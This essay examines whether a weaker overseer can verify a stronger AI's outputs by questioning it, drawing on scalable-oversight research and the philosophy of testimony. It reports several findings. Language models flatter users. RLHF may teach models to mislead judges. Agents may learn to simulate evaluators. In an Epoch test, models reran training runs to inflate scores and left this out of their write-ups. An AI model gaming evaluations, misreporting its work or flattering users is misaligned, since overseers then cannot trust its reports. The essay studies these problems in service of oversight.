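# Can a weaker overseer verify a stronger AI's outputs by questioning it when the AI may be mistaken?

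## The argument that asking is enough, and how a source can fail it

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for methods to let weaker overseers reliably supervise stronger AI systems. The overseer, which may be a person or a less capable model, must decide whether to accept an output that it could not have produced itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that it should do this with substantially fewer resources. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between the two sides, in which the chance of success depends on the gap in capability between them. The simplest method is to ask the stronger system, which can answer questions that the overseer cannot answer alone, including some about the output itself.

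Suppose the manager of a small firm has to sign or refuse a ninety-page supply contract. The firm has no lawyer, but an AI system has written a forty-page review concluding that nothing in the contract exposes the firm to unlimited liability. The manager can read the contract but can't tell how its clauses work together, and she has nobody else to consult before the deadline. She can ask the AI as many questions as she likes.

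Most people in her position would ask, and there is a respectable argument that they would be right to. Nearly everything anyone knows about history, medicine or their own date of birth came to them by testimony: someone offered a statement as true, and they believed it. Spelled out for the AI, the argument runs like this:

1. The source has the right answer.
2. The source says what it believes (or what it computes, for readers who would rather not credit a program with beliefs).
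3. The asker can tell that this is such a source, one that has the right answer and says what it believes.
4. The asker puts the right question and understands the reply.
5. So, by asking and accepting the reply, the asker comes to know the answer.

Nothing here requires the manager to understand contract law, which is the attraction. However far the system's abilities outrun hers, a question costs her the same. The requirement that she can tell what sort of source she has is there to exclude luck: someone who believes a stranger picked at random may end up with a true belief, but it seems generous to call it knowledge. (Philosophers of testimony disagree about how much of this a hearer really needs.)

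### Where the premises give way

Suppose clause 31 caps the firm's liability, a schedule at the back removes the cap for late deliveries, and the AI fails to connect the two. It reports that there is no unlimited liability. The AI is a mistaken source, because it says what it believes but doesn't have the right answer. The argument that asking is enough needs both premises, and here the second fails. Asking whether the AI is sure doesn't help the manager, because it will sincerely say yes. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on automating safety research, describes a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted in the article, regards this as delusional but not necessarily deceptive.

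Now suppose the system has connected the clause and the schedule, and gives the same report anyway. It has the right answer, but the manager doesn't get it, because a deceptive source says something other than what it believes or computes. People often confuse the two cases when they talk about language models. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) measures them separately. The hallucination rate is how often a model answers falsely when simply asked, and the lying rate is how often it answers falsely, on questions where it knows the truth, after a prompt has given it a reason to.

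A source can also tell the asker what she wants to hear, for example when the manager's questions show that she badly wants the deal. Researchers call this sycophancy, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of it. In one study of 11 models, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. In another, a bare statement of the user's opinion reliably induced sycophancy, while a claim to expertise had a negligible effect. The premise that fails is usually that the source says what it believes, because the reply depends on the manager's hopes rather than on the contract. If she had wanted an excuse to walk away, the source might have told her all about the schedule. One simple test is to ask again while leaning the other way. If the answer changes, it was worthless. If it doesn't, flattery becomes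 a less likely explanation, but error remains as likely as before.

In the remaining case the source does nothing wrong. The AI writes that liability "is capped under clause 31, subject to Schedule 4", which is true, but the manager remembers only that it is capped. Or she asks only about clause 31 and gets an accurate answer to the wrong question. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not flagged but identified immediately when they asked about them directly. The premise that the asker puts the right question and understands the reply is hard to meet for someone who doesn't know the subject. An AI could also exploit this. Holland and colleagues point out that a system that makes only correct claims still chooses which ones to present, in what order and with what framing, and that those choices can steer an overseer's interpretation.

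The manager's own biases can also affect the questioning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, single out automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A manager who has read a confidently written forty-page review before asking her first question is exposed to both.

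All four conversations can look the same to her. In each, she asks and comes away believing that the firm's liability has a limit. When the source is mistaken, deceptive or flattering, the premise that she can tell what sort of source she has is also false, because nobody can tell that a source is reliable when it isn't. But she may still be just as confident in that premise. She can't fix this by asking the AI whether it is reliable, because she would need to trust its answer.

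### What human feedback rewards

A client who relies on a human lawyer faces a version of all this, but AI differs partly in how developers train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether the output is correct, whether a human judge with limited time rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimises the score. Where the judges can't tell a good contract review from one that merely looks good, their ratings don't reflect the difference, and neither do the scores of a reward model that imitates those ratings.

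That paper provides only weak evidence that this incentive actually makes models misleading. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF won their models more approval from human judges while barely improving correctness. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, traces much of the effect to faults in the set-up. In the reading-comprehension task, the code cut the stories so short that some 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, and the reward model never saw the story. A model can't learn to be right under those conditions, so it isn't surprising if it learns to be persuasive. The three re-ran only one setting with fixes and a newer model, and there training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They still consider the incentive clearly real in theory, and say it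 has already led production systems that optimised for users' reactions to mislead people.

Better judges might leave much of a model's sycophancy in place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, when a model learns to predict arbitrary text and then to imitate curated responses, and that preference training plays a secondary role. The usual explanation, that sycophancy comes from people's ratings, also has some support. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

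### Why a mistake and a deception need different remedies

An overseer and a mistaken source are both working toward a true answer. The manager can make one more likely by pointing the AI to the schedule, giving it more time or replacing it with a better model. She can also use its reports of its own doubts. None of this works with a deceptive source, which already had the answer. A more capable deceiver is a worse problem, and it can make its follow-up answers consistent with the original falsehood. A good record on questions the manager can check is also weak evidence of honesty, since a source that deceives only where nobody will notice would have a good record too.

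Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this contrast in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable. They prove that, in suitable environments, an honest agent above some threshold of capability is always truthful when it is in a position to work out the answer. It is harder to ensure that the agent is honest. An agent trained to judge whether code is correct, with a human engineer's verdicts as feedback, could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, both policies earn the same reward. They give different answers on code too subtle for the engineer to judge correctly, which is where the agent's help is most needed.

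Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. Their main theorem states that a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training was correct. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. Training may usually produce an honest agent, but correct feedback does not guarantee one. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that is optimal under the training objective in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator.

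It would help an overseer to know whether a source is dishonest or incompetent, but sometimes nobody knows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that it assesses to be true. It also acknowledges that researchers sometimes lack insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

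*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that neither had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models suggested in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

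Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour, though it looks like deception. They also judge that the write-ups' descriptions of the methods "weren't directly untrue", but the descriptions omitted that the methods were unhelpful, not new, or both. A reader who asked only whether each sentence was accurate might have accepted them. Epoch's researchers found the problem by checking the results themselves.

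Such checking can change a result greatly. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR tried to measure the length of software task that Sol can handle. METR estimated about 11 hours if it treated the detected cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours if it let them stand.

### What a passed check is worth

An overseer who can't tell a mistaken source from a deceptive one can accept an answer either through deference, because of who gave it, or through verification, because it passed a check that a wrong answer would probably fail.

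Deferring to the AI can be reasonable. If it is right 75% of the time on questions like the manager's, then by deferring she is also right 75% of the time, which may well be better than she would do on her own. Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which their model was also 75% accurate, and told participants that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They argue that researchers should test whether an oversight protocol outperforms simple deference, which in both cases means being right more than 75% of the time.

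Let the manager ask a follow-up, say for the exact wording that limits the firm's liability, and accept the review only if the reply satisfies her. Suppose right reviews pass this check 90% of the time and wrong ones 60%, because a fluent system can nearly always find some clause that sounds suitable. Out of 1,000 reviews, 750 are right and 675 of those pass; 250 are wrong and 150 of those pass. A review that has passed is therefore right in 675 cases out of 825, or about 82%. Now swap in a check that still passes 90% of right reviews but only 10% of wrong ones. This time 25 wrong reviews get through, and a passed review is right in 675 cases out of 700, about 96%. In terms of odds:

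$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{0.75}{0.25}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Passing the weaker check multiplies the starting odds of 3 to 1 by 1.5, and passing the stronger one multiplies them by 9. Right answers pass 90% of the time under both, so the stronger check is better only because fewer wrong answers pass it. If wrong answers also passed 90% of the time, the manager would still be at 75% after a pass, however reassuring the conversation had been. If a skilled deceiver got 95% of its wrong answers past her, a pass should make her slightly less confident (74%).

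*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds the same idea into a protocol for a person questioning a single language model. A passed check counts towards acceptance only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the model replies. Questions that ask for clarification may show the person where to look next, but they add no evidence. In the paper's example, an organiser tests a conference schedule by drawing one requirement at random from the complete list and comparing it with the original records. If the schedule contains a conflict and the list has 100 entries, each draw exposes it with probability at least 1/100. This guarantee holds whether the source is mistaken or deceptive, but it is very weak. With one conflict in the list, the organiser would need 219 passed draws to match the ninefold effect of the manager's better check,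 while checking every entry once would take only 100 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also allow for an overseer who carries out a check badly. If the manager slips one time in five, and passes the review whenever she slips, her better check passes 28% of wrong reviews and 92% of right ones. After a pass, she is 91% confident that the review is right, instead of 96%.

Asking more questions strengthens a weak check only if a wrong review can fail on a later question after passing the earlier ones. If each question gave it an independent chance of failing, six passes on the 60% check would raise the manager's confidence in a review to about 97%, but if a single failure meant rejection, only 53% of right reviews would pass all six. The chances are seldom independent. A system that overlooked the schedule once will probably overlook it again, and *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*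 (2026) notes that a model's checks on its own work can't detect errors that it makes consistently. In the extreme case, where whatever satisfied the manager the first time satisfies her every time, her confidence is 82% after the first pass and still 82% after the sixth.

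## When being told something gives knowledge

The argument that asking is enough requires the asker to be able to tell that her source has the right answer and says what it believes. If learning from other people always required this, most people would know very little. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to her hotel can't tell whether the stranger knows the area or is being honest. But if the directions are right and she follows them, it would be odd to say that she was only guessing. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what entitles a hearer to believe what she is told, and their answers have different consequences for a hearer who knows that her source is sometimes wrong.

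### Reasons to trust and reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Hume held that people are justified in believing reports only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes him as deriving this confidence from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". This position, called reductionism, reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a modern version with two conditions. The hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated "defeater", meaning evidence that the statement is false or unlikely to be true.

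Elizabeth Fricker's local reductionism holds that a hearer needs a reason to trust the particular speaker on the particular subject. Some other reductionists ask only for reasons to think that people generally tell the truth. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker repeats her earlier objection that such generalisations are a mistake, because reliability varies with the speaker, the topic and the social setting. Most people can accurately report which music they like, for example, but many are much less accurate about politics.

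Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in small children, who have checked almost nothing. He concluded that people are born disposed to believe what they hear and that experience then restrains this disposition. His successors, the anti-reductionists, hold that hearers may accept what a speaker says unless they have a reason to doubt it. One of them, C. A. J. Coady, argues that nobody could do the checking that reductionism demands, because confirming what Alice says means asking Bill, and confirming that Bill is reliable means asking someone else. Tyler Burge argues that an intelligible statement presented as true appears, on its face, to come from a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth.

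Burge's critics ask why a hearer may assume that the speaker's reason is working properly. This is harder to assume of a language model, which would produce intelligible sentences and present them as true whether or not it had reasoned well. James Van Cleve answers Coady's argument by saying that he has confirmed thousands of reports for himself, from the existence of the Taj Mahal to the presence of beer in the fridge, and that what matters is how many of his checks confirmed what he was told, not what share of his beliefs he has checked. This seems right for everyday reports, but the checks are not a random sample, because they all come from questions that the hearer was able to check. A manager who has confirmed fifty of her AI's statements about delivery dates has learned little about how well it reads liability clauses.

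Reductionists object that anti-reductionism permits gullibility. If a hearer needs no positive reason to trust a speaker, she is entitled to believe an anonymous blogger she knows nothing about. Anti-reductionists can require her to stay alert for signs of untrustworthiness, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that their remaining disagreement with Fricker may then be mostly about terminology.

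According to reductionism, a hearer who knows that her source sometimes errs may trust it because of its record on similar questions, and only as much as that record supports. If the AI is right on 75% of questions like hers, she may be 75% confident in its answer, which is well short of believing it outright.

Anti-reductionism is harder to apply. If the mere fact that a speaker can err were a reason for doubt, nobody would ever learn anything by being told, since everyone can err. A known error rate of one in four is more specific, but any given answer is still likely to be true. By the literal definition of a defeater, then, the manager may believe the review outright. I doubt many anti-reductionists would want this result, and they have a way to avoid it.

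An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same name limits the default mainly to simple exchanges about easily known matters on which the speaker has little motive to deceive, such as the time or the location of a petrol station. Even complicated driving directions fall outside this limit. A ninety-page contract surely does too, so on either view the manager needs more than the AI's word.

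Fricker starts from the idea that knowledge can't be a matter of luck. On this view, someone who knows a thing could not easily have formed a similar but false belief in the same way. Since false testimony is easy to come across, a hearer can meet this condition only if she would detect and reject the false statements she might easily encounter. How good this filter must be depends on her surroundings. Fricker imagines a teenager, Ella, whose friends seldom lie and do it badly, so she always notices. Ella then moves to a school full of practised liars, where the same skills no longer protect her.

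Psychologists have found that people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. Fricker replies that the experiments don't show how well hearers do in everyday life, when they can use what they know about the speaker. This defence is less help with an AI. Iizuka points out in *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) that nobody knows whether AI systems give signs of falsehood as humans do, or whether the filters people use on human speakers would detect them.

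A good filter would make the hearer's beliefs much more accurate. It works like the manager's follow-up question, except that the hearer relies on her own judgment to check what she is told. In Iizuka's example, the source is right only 60% of the time, but the hearer correctly sorts true statements from false ones 90% of the time, so about 93% of what she believes is true. If she sorted them no better than a coin toss, only 60% of what she believes would be true. A person who consults an AI because she doesn't know the subject may not do much better than that.

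### What passes from speaker to hearer

Many philosophers have thought that testimony transmits knowledge. On this transmission view, a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it, much as a person can remember today only what she knew before. They usually add that if the speaker does know, and the hearer believes her and has no defeater, then the hearer knows too. This would be useful to an overseer, who could gain the stronger system's knowledge by asking it questions.

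Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* quotes in full Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample, the case of a teacher called Stella. Stella is a creationist on faith and admits that the scientific evidence is against her. She thinks it her duty to teach what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books and tells her fourth-grade class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her. They now seem to know something that Stella doesn't know, because she doesn't believe it.

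Paul Faulkner replies that somebody earlier in the chain did know it, such as the scientists behind Stella's books, and that their knowledge reached the pupils through her. Carter and Nickel answer with a more elaborate case. Three devout physicists hold a religious belief that would be false if a certain particle existed. One of them observes the particle and submits the result to a journal, and the other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm it. All three keep their religious belief. Stella teaches the result, and her pupils apparently learn that the particle exists from a chain of people none of whom believed it. The case is contrived, but the pupils' belief is clearly worth having because the experiment was done properly and two other laboratories got the same result.

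So a speaker can give her listeners knowledge without believing what she says. In a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, Aaron Zimmerman (2008) agrees with Lackey that what matters is whether the testimony itself is reliable. Strictly speaking, Stella is a deceptive source, but her pupils are no worse off. The second premise of the argument for asking, that the source says what it believes, is therefore stronger than necessary.

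Robert Audi objects that if the pupils simply take Stella's word, they are relying on someone who would teach whatever the job required, true or not. If they also have reason to think that the school teaches only what is true, they may know what she teaches them, but not on her word alone. Lackey's Stella is more principled than Audi allows, but her pupils can't see her principles, so their position is still less secure than it looks. The AI counterpart would be the evaluation simulator of Friedl and colleagues, which reports what a human evaluator would say. Its reports are reliable as long as the evaluator is, but an overseer who sees only the reports can't tell when the evaluator stops being reliable.

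The opposite case is a speaker who is unreliable but happens to be right. Suppose a man correctly guesses that Marston Street is the second on the left, comes to believe his guess, and tells a visitor. Fricker holds that the visitor doesn't know where the street is, because the man had no knowledge to give her. Now suppose he does know where Marston Street is, but would have been just as confident, and wrong, about the next street along. Fricker is inclined to say that this visitor does know, even though she might easily have asked about the other street and believed a wrong answer. This conflicts with the demand for an effective filter, which Fricker accepts may be too strong for testimony.

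Fricker reaches the same verdict about Cyril, whose wife Maud usually comes home late because of work and sometimes because of an affair. Maud always says it was work, and she lies well. Fricker thinks that before Cyril learns about the affair, he gains knowledge from Maud's word on the evenings when it really was work. Once he learns about it, he can't rationally rely on her word even when she is telling the truth. The manager is in Cyril's position after the discovery. She has been told that the AI is wrong on a quarter of such questions, so she can't simply take its word, even if this answer comes from the part of the subject it has mastered. The two visitors also had exactly the same conversation, so whatever separates the lucky guess from real knowledge lies in the speaker, where the hearer can't observe it.

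A third person can sometimes make up for an unreliable speaker. In an example from Sanford Goldberg, a writer replaces the milk carton in his fridge with an empty one each morning, but forgets one day. A guest sees the carton and tells a friend that there is milk. The guest is right only by luck, but the writer is standing nearby and would have corrected a false report, so Goldberg thinks the friend knows there is milk. One objection, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the friend's belief then rests partly on the writer and isn't safe until the writer has had time to object. Either way, the friend is protected by somebody who knows the truth and would speak up, and the manager has nobody like that.

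Even a speaker with excellent justification for a claim may not be able to pass it on by telling someone the claim. Peet and Pitcovski, in *Lost in Transmission*, describe a patient who has one of two conditions, one treated by amputating an arm and the other a leg. The first doctor has studied the case for a year and has overwhelming evidence that it is the arm. The patient knows nothing of that work, and a second doctor is available next door at no cost. The first doctor doesn't need a second opinion, but the patient would be reckless to have surgery without one. If her justification had passed to him, he wouldn't need one either. Defenders of transmission can say that only part of the justification passes to the listener, but Peet and Pitcovski reply that they must then explain which part. Likewise, however good the AI's justification is, the manager should be only as confident in what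 it tells her as her reasons for trusting it allow.

### A source that cannot err or lie

All these difficulties arise because a speaker might be wrong or insincere. Theology offers a case in which the speaker can be neither. In 1870 the First Vatican Council declared that Catholics believe what God has revealed because of the authority of God, who can neither be deceived nor deceive. This is deference in its purest form, since believers are to accept the content because of who revealed it, not because they can see for themselves that it is true.

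John Locke had accepted that premise nearly two centuries earlier but denied that it settles the matter. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (book IV, chapter xviii) he agrees that whatever God has revealed is certainly true, but adds that "whether it be a divine revelation or no, reason must judge". Reason must also judge what the words mean. In his example, Noah saw the flood, but a later reader has only a book, and can't be as sure that Moses wrote it under inspiration as she would be if she had watched him write. Even if God cannot err, she can't be more confident in the flood than she is that Moses wrote the book under inspiration. The Council named miracles and prophecies as outward signs by which people could recognise a revelation, so it did not ask for blind acceptance either.

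The same holds for a perfect contract-reading AI. Suppose the manager is 95% sure that the review in her inbox really came from it, unaltered, and 90% sure that she has understood the review correctly. If the two are independent, she can be only about 86% sure that what she now believes is what the system told her, even though the system is infallible. Trusting such a source unconditionally does not help either. Lackey describes a man, Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence against it. Kevin knows that he is moving to Brooklyn and truthfully tells Quinn so, but Lackey denies that Quinn then knows it too.

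Even an infallible source may be unable to vouch for itself. Robert Bass argues that no being could know that it was omniscient, and concludes that no being is. He imagines "hiders", beings able to conceal their existence perfectly from everyone else. An omniscient being would have to know that there are no hiders, but it can't find this out by looking, because a world with hiders in hiding looks exactly like a world without them. It would need a proof that hiders are impossible, and that proof can't assume that the being is omniscient, because its omniscience is what is in question.

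Bass admits that he has not shown hiders to be possible in the broadest sense, and a critic could say that he requires too much for knowledge. He allows that Susan can know it is raining without ruling out a film crew with special effects, and it isn't obvious why she could do that while an omniscient being would have to rule out hiders. But he has a second argument, which he calls the identification problem. Even with a proof that some omniscient being exists, the being reading the proof would still have to know that it was the one described. An infinite memory wouldn't be enough, because something hidden might have sustained it all along. If Bass is right, a source that was right about everything else could not know that it was never wrong, and a hearer could hardly learn this from the source's word.

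### Testimony or an instrument reading

The speakers so far have been people, or at least minds. Iizuka compares asking a friend who the 39th President of the United States was with typing the question into ChatGPT. Both answer "Jimmy Carter", and the asker believes it. But people also learn the temperature from a thermometer, and no one considers its reading testimony.

The main argument for treating AI output as an instrument reading is that the AI takes no responsibility for its truth. On some accounts of testimony, a person who tells you something not only provides evidence but also invites you to trust her and takes responsibility for its being true. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because it assumes no such responsibility. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) notes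 that most writers on AI ethics deny that machines can be moral agents, so that responsibility for what machines do always returns to one or more people. If the review is wrong, the manager may have a complaint against the company that sold her the system, but the system has not broken a promise to her.

Ernest Sosa's account of instruments, as Iizuka presents it, requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming so, such as past experience or what other people have told her. The account doesn't fit AI perfectly, because an AI produces sentences and instruments such as thermometers don't. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both the instrument-based and testimony-based categories and proposes a third, technology-based belief. Iizuka objects that nobody has yet worked out when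 such beliefs would be justified.

By contrast, Wheeler's *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020) argues that at least some robots can give testimony. According to Iizuka, Wheeler's criterion is whether the machine can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted that chatbots such as ChatGPT could do this, but researchers now measure how often language models lie.

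A second argument starts from how people behave. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who convey information as participants in an inquiry, from sources of information, from which an inquirer gleans what she can. Miranda Fricker later used the distinction in her work on injustice towards speakers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that people ordinarily treat AI systems as informants. They dispute the answers, accept retractions as corrections and become annoyed at evasions, none of which they do with a thermometer. Petruzella answers the objection that this is just anthropomorphism by arguing that people who rely on the answers and demand reasons for them have already taken on the commitments of the practice. That may be a good argument for treating AI statements consistently, which is its purpose. It does little to show that the statements are reliable,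 since people can argue just as earnestly with a system that is usually wrong.

The classification matters to a hearer because the two categories carry different duties. According to *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)* (Ganapini, 2021), anti-reductionists hold that people may believe one another without positive reasons, and a speaker who turns out to be wrong can be blamed. The user of a watch always needs some reason to think that it works. If the permission to believe without positive reasons depends on a speaker who takes responsibility, the manager can't extend it to an AI, and she needs positive reasons to believe the AI whatever her view of human testimony.

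The manager needs evidence that the system is reliable, as she would for a thermometer, but she also has to consider whether it has been trained or prompted in a way that gives it a reason to mislead her, as she would with a person. Calibration works for a thermometer because its reading doesn't depend on who is looking or what they hope to see. A system that meets Wheeler's criterion might respond differently depending on either, so a good record under test may not carry over to the cases that matter.

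Iizuka suggests classifying the belief by how the hearer takes the output, not by what the machine is. Someone who accepts the output at face value treats the machine as a testifier. Someone who interprets it treats the machine as an instrument, as when a person sees 1:55:06 on a clock and concludes that it is about five to two. People also interpret human speakers. In another of Goldberg's examples, a man reports seeing Jones at a party in a pink shirt. The hearer knows that Jones was out of town, and concludes that somebody at the party wore a pink shirt. The manager can likewise accept her review at face value or interpret it. If she accepts it, she believes that the contract exposes the firm to no unlimited liability, which is false if Schedule 4 removes the cap. If she interprets it, she can conclude that a system that is wrong on a quarter of such questions found no unlimited liability,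 which is true whatever the schedule contains.

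## Deferring to a source one cannot assess

The manager can tell how much to trust her AI's review only if she knows how often such reviews are wrong, and someone has to find that out by comparing them with the right answers. She can't do it herself because she doesn't know contract law, which is why she needs the review. This is known as the novice's problem, where anyone who lacks some piece of knowledge also seems unable to tell who has it.

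In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates and Critias examine the idea that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what knowledge is that includes no particular subject. Socrates thinks someone who had only this knowledge could not tell a real doctor from a false one. A doctor's subject is health and disease, so the examiner would have to ask about those and then judge whether the doctor's statements were true and his treatments right, which only another doctor can do. The examiner would therefore fail to detect both a deceptive source, who pretends to know medicine, and a mistaken one, who wrongly thinks he knows it.

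Augustine similarly argues in *On the Profit of Believing* that a fool can't recognise a wise man. A sign helps only people who already know what it is a sign of. Someone who owns no gold can still learn to recognise it, because gold is visible, but wisdom is in the mind, where seeing it and having it are the same thing. His solution, a few sections later, is that God provided miracles, which even fools can see with their eyes.

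Everyday life suggests that people can sometimes assess knowledge they don't have, contrary to what Plato's and Augustine's arguments assume. A patient can notice that her fever has gone without understanding medicine. Like a miracle, a cure is visible to an ignorant person and, one hopes, goes together with knowledge. The manager has no comparable sign that the contract review is right, because an error in it won't show until there is a dispute.

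Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, concedes that a layman can expose only the more obvious quacks by asking questions, but argues that the layman should defer to experts anyway. Hardwig believes that relativity is correct, though he can't read the books that support it, because he has good reason to think that physicists have good reasons. The physicists are in much the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how a given number in the paper was reached, and none of whom could have done the experiment alone. If each author had insisted on checking everything, nobody would know the result.

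Hardwig says a layman may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are any good, even if they still seem good to the layman. So if the manager asked about Schedule 4 and the AI replied that it didn't matter, she would have to accept that answer. Hardwig makes an exception for experts who are biased or acting in bad faith, and he observes that this danger is smaller among peers, who test one another's arguments and will find such people out. An AI much stronger than any person has no human peers who can test its arguments this way, so part of what makes Hardwig's deference reasonable is missing.

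### What a novice can go by

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a layman's trust need not be blind, as Hardwig says it is. He asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and most of this evidence is less useful when the source is an AI that knows far more than the asker and can argue fluently for either side.

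A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because judging many of its premises, and how well they support the conclusion, requires knowledge of the expert's field. She can still notice that one expert has a rebuttal for every point while the other has none, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this inference needs care, since a practised debater can seem better informed than he is. The inference is almost useless with a fluent AI. If the system could have defended the opposite conclusion just as smoothly, its performance should leave the manager's odds unchanged. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it, and training on human ratings creates something like that market.

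The reasoning that many chatbots display may make matters worse. It looks like a person thinking a problem through, but Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They also cite evidence that an explanation can raise people's trust in an AI even when the explanation's content is random. The manager is left with the part of the argument she can check herself. For example, she can check the claim that Schedule 4 never mentions clause 31 by reading Schedule 4.

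Now suppose that a second AI reads the contract and agrees with the first. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{second agrees}\mid\text{first is right})}{P(\text{second agrees}\mid\text{first is wrong})}$$

A guru's blind follower agrees with him whether he is right or wrong, so this ratio is 1, and adding more such followers provides no further evidence. A second system that endorsed 80% of the first one's right reviews and 80% of its wrong ones would also add nothing. If it endorsed 90% of the right reviews and only 30% of the wrong ones, its agreement would raise the manager's confidence from 75% to 90%, but she can't tell which kind of second system she has. Goldman thinks a novice often has reason to presume that scientists are partly independent, because she can expect them to criticise one another's views.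 She has less reason to presume this of two models that learned from much the same text and may share errors.

Asking a third party to appraise the AI helps only if the third party can judge the answers. As Hardwig says, a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. Testing a system on questions with known answers can meet this requirement, though people often do it badly. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that, among studies claiming AI had surpassed clinicians, only a tiny fraction were designed in a way that could support the claim. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) want trust in AI to rest on properties that people can verify, including demonstrable competence. That seems right, but a system can most easily demonstrate competence where people already know the answers, and its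 examiners also lack expertise on questions that only the AI can answer.

A novice can often find out about interests and biases more easily. Goldman reports a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI has no shares or consulting fees, but its developer has commercial interests, and its training may have rewarded it for pleasing people. If every available system went through similar training, the manager has no unbiased rival to prefer. Goldman admits that novices struggle with a bias that affects a whole discipline. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, adds that a novice can lack good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity without having good grounds to distrust it. The manager may well be in this position with an AI.

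Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an answer that only experts can reach, but the same answer may become easy to check later. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such answers right presumably has some special way of knowing, especially if there are too many possible answers for lucky guessing. A source's fluency undermines this evidence less than it undermines the other kinds, because speaking well doesn't make a prediction come true.

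### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

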